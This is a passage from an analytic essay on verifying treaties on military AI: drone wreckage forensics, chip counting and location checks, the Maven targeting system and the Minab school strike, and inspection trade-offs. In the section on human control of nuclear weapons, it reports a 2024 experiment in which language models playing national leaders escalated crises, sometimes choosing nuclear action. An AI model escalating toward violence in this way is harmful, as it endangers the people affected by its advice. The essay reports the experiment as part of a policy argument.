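Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's parts fit that description. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* says the drone presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, since its single GPS module suggests that its makers had given up on satellite navigation under Ukrainian jamming. But the modem held a Ukrainian SIM card, and UNITED24 Media reports that operators could use the mobile network to take manual control. A recovered V2U is therefore evidence that the drone could attack either autonomously or under manual control,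 but its parts alone don't show which method the crew used.

The published evidence on the Shahed is thinner. Ukrainian experts told UNITED24 Media that it kept the standard model's flight controller and navigation system, and they described its AI capabilities only as potential. Better video streaming could equally mean that a person was watching. Calibre Defence notes that many companies working on military AI use the Nvidia boards, including the Western firms Helsing and Skydio. The boards are therefore not a sign of a secret weapons programme. For the S-71M, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports the date on the computer, which helps investigators follow the supply chain but gives little evidence of who picks the missile's target.

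The Molniya drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The computer held terrain images for navigation, and its code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

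Radio silence, a missing antenna and code for recognising targets are much stronger evidence of autonomous use together than separately. A drone that sends no signals could still be receiving commands, but not without an antenna. Flying to fixed coordinates would explain the missing antenna, but not the target-recognition code. The fact that six drones flew as a group doesn't strengthen the case, because a handful of pilots could fly them.

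The published accounts support the conclusion that no person was guiding the drone that killed the three people when it crashed, but not that its software had selected what it hit. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. According to Meduza, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone never reached its target. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The published accounts mention no log showing that it had already picked out a propane tank.

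Russia could also argue that its operators chose the target by choosing the petrol station. Given the CCW group's exception for a "specific group of targets", whether that argument holds could depend on whether the mission orders specified that station's tanks or any propane tank in the area.

### Who holds the wreckage

UN panels have no army to secure wreckage, so in practice their access to it depends on whoever controls the ground where it falls. The Libya panel's rules favoured on-site observation and photographs, and required several independent sources where that was impossible. The panel reported travelling to Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates either didn't answer its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail.

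Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, identifies recovered components and traces where they came from. This can show how a chip reached a drone factory, but not whether a person or software selected a target. Most of the published work on drones in Ukraine comes from the country's intelligence agency and forensic specialists. They have the best access, but Ukraine is a party to the war.

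Custody of a captured weapon can become complicated, as it did with a Russian-made Pantsir air-defence vehicle in Libya. Government forces took it nearly intact from Haftar's side in May 2020, and an armed group moved it to the town of Zuwarah. After negotiations, it went to Tripoli's airport under Turkish protection. The United States then acquired it through a programme for studying foreign weapons and flew it out of the country. The United Nations panel judged that this removal also broke the embargo, and the United States gave no relevant information in reply to the panel's questions. Had the Pantsir been an autonomous drone, an outside investigator could not have known whether one of these holders had altered its software.

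Once investigators reach a wrecked drone, they can protect the evidence with ordinary digital forensics. They photograph the wreck where it fell, record its serial numbers and log everyone who handles it. They copy the memory without starting the drone's computer, which could change files or trigger an erase routine. They also take a cryptographic hash of the copy, so a second laboratory can confirm that it has the same data. Chemical weapons inspectors already send portions of one sample to more than one laboratory, and digital evidence is easier to share because every copy is exact.

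None of this shows what happened to a wreck before investigators arrived. An army could buy a Jetson Orin, load it with code for attacking ambulances, and put it in a genuine enemy wreck. Unencrypted memory like that at Zaporizhzhia helps investigators read the code, but it would also make it easier to plant files. Nothing published suggests that Ukraine did this. A treaty organisation would still have to rule out tampering, most convincingly by collecting several wrecks itself from different places and finding the same software in each.

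Recovered drones are a skewed sample even when the side that captures them handles them honestly. Ukraine and Russia each have reason to publish what they find in the other's drones, but little to gain from publishing ordinary wrecks. The drones that survive intact are often those that malfunctioned. Recovered drones can therefore prove that a type of software exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an army uses it.

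Encryption would remove much of the evidence that made the Zaporizhzhia case persuasive. Examiners could still see that the drone had a camera and a computer and no antenna, but they couldn't read the list of objects it was programmed to look for. Kallenborn adds that investigators can often get reference copies of a commercial drone's software, but not of a military one's. A self-destruct charge may leave no data or recognisable parts. Armies have good reason to use encryption and self-destruct charges to stop an enemy from copying their drones, so a treaty organisation couldn't treat either as a sign of guilt. A treaty would give armies another reason to use them, because readable memory could become evidence of a violation.

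### A weapon that could attack alone, and one that did

Whether these limits matter depends on what a treaty prohibits. If it bans possession, one authentic drone with readable code for selecting targets could be enough to show a violation, even if nobody knows how its last flight ended. The CCW group's definition is based on what a system "is capable of", and captured software is direct evidence of that. It could also reveal an autonomous mode that inspectors would probably never have been allowed to look for in a depot.

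Verifying a ban on autonomous use requires evidence about a particular attack. For a drone that a pilot can also fly, such as the V2U, investigators would need the drone's log, an intercepted order, or the operator's record, if the accused state had kept one and chose to release it. For a drone that never had a control link, the lack of a receiver provides much of that evidence, and the remaining dispute is over what the people who launched it had decided beforehand.

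Forensics can work fairly quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that the V2U entered combat in February 2025 and that Ukraine published its components that June. Large violations are easier to catch than small ones. If one autonomous drone in 100 comes down in readable condition, 1,000 flights would leave about ten for examiners, while a trial with 20 drones would have a roughly 80 per cent chance of leaving none. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari discusses one reported small-scale case, a single Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer publicly disclosed it two years later.

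## How could AI in command systems and data centres be verified?

Targeting and planning software leaves no wreckage for investigators to recover. US Central Command, which carried out the February 2026 attack on Iran, is headquartered in Tampa, more than 10,000 kilometres from Iran. A decision-support system used there could run on a server in the building or in a shared cloud, where the provider may move work between data centres without telling the user. Staff could also put copies on a ship or on a small computer near the front. The same system could therefore be in several places at once, and finding one copy would not help an inspector locate the others.

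Counting copies of an AI model is impractical, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on the computers. These proposals work much better for verifying a model's training than its use.

### Training needs a large site, but use may not

Developers train the largest AI models by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 American homes use. The trained model is stored as a file. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each and fits on a memory card. A headquarters that runs the model on one server with eight chips needs about 10 kilowatts for it, which a generator towed behind a truck can supply.

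Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controlling AI through computing power works best during training, and that controlling chips is far less effective once a model exists. Copies can also spread, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the website 4chan despite the company's attempts to limit access. Open-source equivalents of two leading models appeared within 15 months of the originals.

A limit on training would also need regular revision. Lamberth and Scharre note that the computing power needed to reach a given score on one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 625 in three years. Daley adds in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that developers can now improve a model's abilities by giving it more computing time while it is in use, with no new training run to detect.

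Daley still considers large training runs worth monitoring as a source of warning, and imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set size and let a joint body monitor it. Such an agreement could reveal that a rival was building a much stronger model, but not whether its army had put an existing model into a targeting system.

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

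*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to check both that owners use large computing clusters as declared and that no large undeclared uses exist. The paper's methods cover activity involving thousands of chips for several months.

A declaration would list each large data centre and its chips. Governments might regard the locations as sensitive, but Baker points out in the earlier study of nuclear treaties that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites. Inspectors could still miss undeclared data centres. In the 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

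Chips are easier to account for than small drones, because few factories can make the most advanced chips and data centres use them for years. The formula of stock plus production minus destruction could therefore work for chips. Monitors would need access to factories in every country that makes them, and a reliable count of the chips sold before monitoring began.

Inspectors could then compare serial numbers in a data centre with the list, but serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In a 2026 US indictment, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro are accused of hiding the smuggling of servers to China by staging non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which describes the case, recommends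 checking that equipment works and, for stronger proof, having a running chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key.

Another proposal is to choose chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy. A chip smuggled abroad would be hard to bring back in time. These checks might suit a commercial data centre, which replaces failed chips anyway, but a defence ministry is unlikely to send parts of a classified server to a rival's embassy.

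### Power meters, satellites and usage logs

Satellites can photograph a new data centre, its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid, and thermal sensors may show whether it is running. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. A state could hide a cluster inside an existing factory or a base that already uses a lot of electricity, and a single server would not noticeably increase an office building's electricity use.

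Power meters inside a declared data centre are more informative, because they can show roughly how hard the chips are working. Combined with usage logs, they allow a form of bookkeeping:

1. The owner records each job, including its code, its data and how many chips it used for how long, in a log that reveals later changes.
2. The verifier picks some jobs and repeats parts of them on a small cluster that both sides trust.
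3. If the results match, the log describes those jobs correctly.
4. The verifier adds up all the logged work and compares it with the total that the power readings imply.

A data centre with 10,000 chips would provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A secret training run on 1,000 of them all month would take 720,000 chip-hours, or 10 per cent of the total, and leave a gap that the owner would have to explain. A targeting tool running on eight chips all month would take 5,760, or 0.08 per cent. Ordinary changes in workload and cooling would hide a gap that small from power readings.

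Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They find plausible answers to every problem they identify, but warn that cheats could probably get round the hardware methods until much more research is done. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology and are the only methods that might readily expose a small military system, because an engineer who worked on it knows what it is for.

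A check on training must also be fast enough to meet Nitze's standard, which means detecting a forbidden run while the chips are still running. Daley observes that if monitors detect the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they provide information but no warning.

### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

A chip location check estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. *Near-Term Verification Methods* and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describe the main steps. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, as in remote attestation, and the chip answers using its secret key. The landmark then measures the round-trip time and converts it into a maximum distance:

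distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark, inside a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, but it could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside all their circles.

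The method is strong because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore through fibre. The limit is looser if part of the route is a radio or satellite link, where signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could then be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

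Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so most chips are much closer than the maximum distance. A verifier who wants a more precise estimate has to assume a typical delay, which gives owners a way to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use unusually fast private links to make a distant chip look closer, or take over a landmark and falsify its measurements.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used reply times and the speed of light to check a chip's location. The measurements were consistent with the chip's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false sites around the world, but the other two passed. Timing can therefore catch some false claims about which continent a chip is on. The method discarded one of the 169 probes that responded because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered location, which was probably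 wrong.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This precision may be enough to place a chip in the right country, but a military headquarters and a hospital could easily be within 20 miles of each other.

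The check also requires a network connection, so it can't find offline chips in a warehouse or a lorry. Nor can a landmark reach the many classified computers that armies keep off the public internet. Treating a missing reply as a violation would therefore implicate a large part of any modern army. Even when a chip does reply, the reply is the same whether the chip is translating documents or ranking targets.

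### Location checks in law and on the market

The United States is moving towards chip location checks to stop smuggling to China, outside any arms control agreement. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

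The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, but not necessarily a location check. The committee's version, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists periodic audits at the buyer's site as one option and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move equipment before the auditors arrive.

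The Semiconductor Industry Association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track chips, according to an interview with Foster summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

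On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and will let customers confirm their hardware's identity and location during US government audits. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not announced a start date for the requirement or penalties for ignoring it.

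Fleet Intelligence began as a management tool. Nvidia describes it mainly as a way to track inventory, equipment faults and software integrity, and it reports on servers the customer has enrolled. That is useful if the company is honest, but a dishonest one could leave servers out, so the physical checks matter. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components. US rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November.

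These measures would give a treaty organisation working technology and some experience of how owners cheat, but not much coverage. The act deals with American chips sent abroad, so it excludes chips in the Pentagon's own data centres and chips that China makes for itself. To cover those, the American and Chinese governments would have to accept on their own territory what Washington now demands of foreign buyers.

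### Can any of these checks recognise military use?

None of the hardware checks can reliably show whether a data centre is running military AI. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. All of them use electricity and chips in much the same way.

Customer records are somewhat better evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a buyer's declared use with its known line of business, and auditing how much capacity cloud companies give each customer. They rate the effectiveness of the comparison as low and that of the audits as medium. These checks might expose a furniture company that rents 5,000 AI chips. They would probably help less with a defence ministry, which is openly military and may use one account to plan fuel deliveries, translate documents and select targets, because a treaty would probably permit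 most of that work.

A verifier would have to see the software and its data to identify the forbidden part. Baker and colleagues' strongest methods aim to establish what models, data and code a cluster used, so that the verifier could test them. Testing the model might still not show whether it was put to a forbidden use, because a general-purpose model that can compare warehouse locations can also compare bombing targets.

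Most of the features that distinguish a targeting system are outside the AI model itself. The system receives satellite images and intercepted signals, stores lists of potential targets and passes selected ones to people who can order attacks. An inspector who could see these connections would quickly recognise the system, but the connections are among an army's most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors may therefore have to verify command software through records of particular decisions, similar to the records proposed for drone attacks.

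### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and created no inspections, data exchange or agreed definition of human control. Lamberth and Scharre had warned a year earlier that a rival would probably be unable to tell whether a state was complying with limits on AI in nuclear command.

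The Soviet Perimeter system shows how hard it can be for outsiders to learn how automated a command system is. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed or cut off its leaders. According to most accounts, a small crew in a bunker kept the final decision. Perimeter became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and outsiders still argue about how much of it was automatic.

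The Lima statement also covers only the last step, a president's decision. Before that, other people and machines have to detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real and set out the options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a US strategy for connecting forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, in which AI would help to interpret incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into it. AI could therefore influence what a president believes in the few minutes available to decide, and this would not breach the statement.

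Some evidence suggests that AI advice could be dangerous. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models acted as national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated to some degree, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, and a simulation is a poor guide to how an army would use a language model, but the results show why a rule that covers only the final decision may be too narrow.

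A stricter commitment could also cover warning and planning. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review came close to this by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The stricter commitment would be even harder to verify, since inspectors would have to examine warning centres and planning software as well as launch controls.

In principle, inspectors could trace the path of a nuclear launch order and confirm that it cannot proceed without human action, much as Mittelsteadt proposed for a drone's weapon release. No nuclear power would willingly show a rival that path, because the rival might learn how to block or forge an order. More realistically, officials from different states could explain their procedures to each other and notify each other of major changes. That could expose contradictions and misunderstandings, but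 a state could still lie about its procedures.

The commitment may be worth having anyway. Leaders have their own strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they are less tempted to cheat than they would be under a cap on useful weapons. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, the fear that led to Perimeter. Reassuring such a state that its command would survive would probably do more for human control than asking to inspect its software.

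### Maven and the school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it can be to establish what a decision-support system did, even when nobody disputes which weapon hit the target. The most detailed public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. It reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the site and that at least 123 children were among the dead.

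According to those officials, the error began years before anyone entered the site into the Maven Smart System. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when the attack began.

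That classification went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Officials said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site.

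Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The public record doesn't contradict the claim about the software. Officers copying the same database entry onto a paper list could have made the same mistake, although they would have had more time to notice it.

News reports differ on whether software recommended the school as a target. The Bloomberg account says the site "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", without saying whether software or staff recommended it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that account as saying Maven recommended the school. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but no public evidence confirms this.

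Only the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran has investigated the attack and published its findings. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. It could conclude this from the state of the site and the duty to check it. An outside body would need the records below to determine what part Maven played.

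| Question | Records needed | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the site still listed as military? | The database entry with every edit and date, and the analyst's 2019 note | Officials say the note was in a separate system |
| Did software recommend the site? | The version of Maven in use, the data it received and its ranking of targets | Accounts differ |
| Did Maven warn anyone? | All alerts, and what users did with them | Officials say some staff expected warnings |
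| Who approved the attack, and after what review? | Each reviewer's identity, what they saw and how long they spent | No names or times |
| Did anyone check for civilians? | The review file, or a log showing that none existed | Officials say the civilian-harm team did not review the site |

A treaty could require armies to keep such records and deposit hashes of them with an outside body, as Altmann suggests for drone attacks. The software version matters as much as the logs. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An inspector who tested the current system might find that it catches the Minab error and learn nothing about what staff saw in February.

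People probably chose the target and ordered the launch in this attack, in which case a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Knowing the location or power use of Maven's servers would not have helped either. The relevant evidence was in one database entry, one analyst's note and the decisions of the people who reviewed the target.

The Pentagon has that evidence and has not shared it. Its inquiry began in March and had been nearly complete for months, but in October officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By then, both chambers of Congress had drafted provisions to compel the report's release. An international body would have far less leverage over the Pentagon than the legislators who approve its budget.

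## What will states refuse to show inspectors or share?

The midterm elections seem to explain much of the Pentagon's delay over Minab, but governments that refuse access to outsiders more often cite security. A government that complies with an agreement can have as much reason to cite it as one that cheats. An inspector who comes to count a brigade's drones also sees how many guards the depot has and how well stocked it is. A rival could use that information in an attack even if the brigade had followed every rule.

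Coe and Vaynman modeled this transparency–security trade-off mathematically, using two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. Under an agreement, the monitoring state offers the other a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns, through war or an arms build-up, than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, the two states can't make a deal, even though a deal would save both of them money.

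Suppose a rival will accept a limit on the brigade's drones only if it has a 34 per cent chance of detecting forbidden software each month. The army could let inspectors examine the circuit that releases the weapon, but that gives them only a 20 per cent chance. Letting them copy all the software would raise the chance to 60 per cent, but it would also show the rival how to blind the drones, which the army won't accept. The two sides would need an inspection that reaches 34 per cent and reveals less than a full copy of the software would.

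### How fast arming raises the requirement

Some agreements need no inspectors, because satellites and spies are enough. For these, Coe and Vaynman derive the condition

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols describe one period of time, such as a month:

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within the period.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects the attempt.
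- S is the value the agreement creates for the two states together, compared with what they would get if it collapsed. It is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward.
- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- G is the gain from arming successfully, compared with getting caught.

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose. The state forfeits the reward if its rival detects the attempt to arm, and also if the attempt succeeds, because in the model a newly armed state reveals its strength to use it in bargaining. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost.

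For illustration, let δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 4 and G = 10. If λ is 0.1, the right side comes to 0.85, and the agreement holds only if τ is at least 0.14. If λ doubles to 0.2, the required chance of detection rises to 0.34. At 0.3 it is 0.61, and at 0.4 it is 0.96. (These figures keep S and G fixed, whereas in the full model they would also shift as arming became faster.)

Software makes λ large. A state that needs ten months on average to build a forbidden force has a λ of about 0.1 per month, so its rival needs roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting the work each month. An army that needs two days on average to load autonomous software onto its drones has a λ of about 0.1 per five hours. Its rival would need a similar chance of detection every five hours, and satellite images don't show software.

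In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states could always agree on enough of them, no matter how fast or decisive the arming. The rival would see the build-up begin and be no worse off than without an agreement, and both states would save money while the agreement held. Fast conversion matters because it means inspectors need more access, possibly more than an army can safely give.

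Two of the model's assumptions favor arms control for drones. An army planning a surprise attack would keep a new autonomous mode secret, not show it off as the model assumes, so more would depend on detection. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results, but a sensor network that raised 18 false alarms a month for one brigade might.

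### Saddam's palaces and Britain's bare cupboard

Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, although it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his regime and his life. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents organise a revolt or a coup. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

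In Iraq, the sites inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam Hussein to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search would have shown how guards protected them. The office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

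Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war. That seems too strong, since Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone, and Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the case is good evidence that refusing inspection does not prove guilt. An army that keeps inspectors away from its drone software may be hiding an autonomous mode, or only the frequencies on which the drones are easiest to jam.

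Britain had military weaknesses to hide between the world wars. The great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington and London. These treaties didn't need inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The powers could not limit armies and air forces the same way, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription gave countries trained men they could call up quickly. Inspections could have solved this problem, and British and French officials thought they had worked in Germany after 1919.

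The Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and French leaders who saw the stocks might have stopped believing the promise. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn how poorly defended the Philippines were. A modern army short of warheads or trained drone crews would have the same reason to refuse a count, even if it held fewer drones than a treaty allowed.

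### Drones in a study of 24 technologies

Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are riskier to inspect than others. They compared 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons and rated each on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Wide use makes inspection riskier because an inspector who examines one item can learn about many others that the agreement does not cover.

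Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies by how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones and by how few places the technology is used. Long-range missiles have rated well on both scales since about 1970, when their silos stopped looking like space-launch pads. Nuclear technology rates badly on the first scale, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but states have accepted intensive inspections because it stays at a few isolated sites. Drones have rated badly on both scales since about 2006, and so do cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites. Vaynman and Volpe call this group a "dead zone", and the only agreement they found in it is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. They expect AI to fall into this group too.

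This record is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out an agreement. It covers only five technologies, and politics may explain some of the failures. US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons, for example, took place as relations worsened, although Vaynman and Volpe found that verification had stalled the talks before the final break.

"Drones" is also a very broad class. Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and the CFE Treaty limited combat aircraft with restricted inspections. A Reaper has more in common with those aircraft than with a hobbyist's quadcopter, so the rating for drones is more informative about small drones than large ones. Limits on small drones may be even harder to verify than the rating suggests, because it reflects only whether observers can tell a military drone from a civilian one. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on autonomous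 weapons would also have to distinguish between military drones that differ only in their software.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour in such cases, though they would learn about violations only after the damage was done. Anti-satellite weapons offer some support for this. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and other states can check the pledge because such a test scatters debris that radars can track. A rule that a person must order every attack also regulates behaviour, but a drone strike leaves far less evidence of whether a person ordered it.

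### Covers and closed doors

Past treaties gave hosts several lawful ways to hide things. Under the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, a host could declare any equipment, structure or location a "sensitive point" and restrict access to it. Hosts could also shroud individual items of equipment. The British legal version of these rules, *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), lets inspectors take photographs but puts special limits on pictures of sensitive points. The *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991* excludes rooms with narrow doors from inspection, which would put most small drones out of inspectors' reach.

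In return, the host's escorts had to declare whether a covered object or closed place held any weapons that the treaty limited. For look-alike vehicles, *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* let the host cover sensitive equipment before opening the hatches.

These covers barely hindered verification because the inspectors did not need to see what was under them. An inspector can count tanks without examining their gunsights. But on a drone, the army most wants to cover the camera, processor and software, which are also the evidence of whether the drone can attack on its own.

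### Managed access to suspected chemical weapons sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the CFE Treaty. A state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. To make these inspections acceptable to states, the negotiators developed managed access, rules that let inspectors check a specific point while the host hides unrelated secrets.

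The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present or absent, so that a sample doesn't reveal a company's recipe. It can also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it can allow only one inspector into some areas.

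A host that uses these protections must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that the hidden item doesn't violate the agreement. The host might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may restrict access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. The ban on concealing violations is hard to enforce because inspectors can't see what the host is hiding.

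Managed access would suit some checks on military AI. Inspectors could pick 20 of a depot's 200 crates at random, or examine a drone's weapon release with the rest of the airframe covered. The presence-or-absence rule is a good model for a device that shows only whether the software's hash matches an approved one.

The timetable is much less suitable. The host and the inspectors may argue for days over the site's boundary, and the host has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it in. Chemical residues can survive four and a half days of cleaning, but a technician can replace a drone's software in minutes. Monitoring the exits during the wait would not prevent that, and it might not keep small drones inside either, since the rules exempt people and private cars leaving the site from inspection. A version for drones would need to have the selected weapons sealed immediately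 and bar the host from logging off the computers that inspectors had come to check.

Nobody knows how well these rules would work against a determined government. In the convention's first 25 years, no party requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States accused Iran of violations and Cuba accused the United States. Inspectors have used milder versions of the same protections during routine visits to declared sites.

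### What happens to the information afterwards

The convention also has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the treaty organisation must, if necessary, make information less sensitive before passing it on. Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, this annex binds the parties as fully as the main text.

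Commercial secrets were a large part of the problem, because inspectors would visit ordinary chemical companies. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, concluded in 1993 that verification unavoidably conflicted with protecting trade secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections. Companies that make drone software could also prepare, for instance by keeping the code that controls the weapon separate from everything else.

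An international body might in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and telling the other parties only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep spies out, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. The chemical weapons rules bar nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team, which helps, but an inspector from a third country may still share what they saw with an ally.

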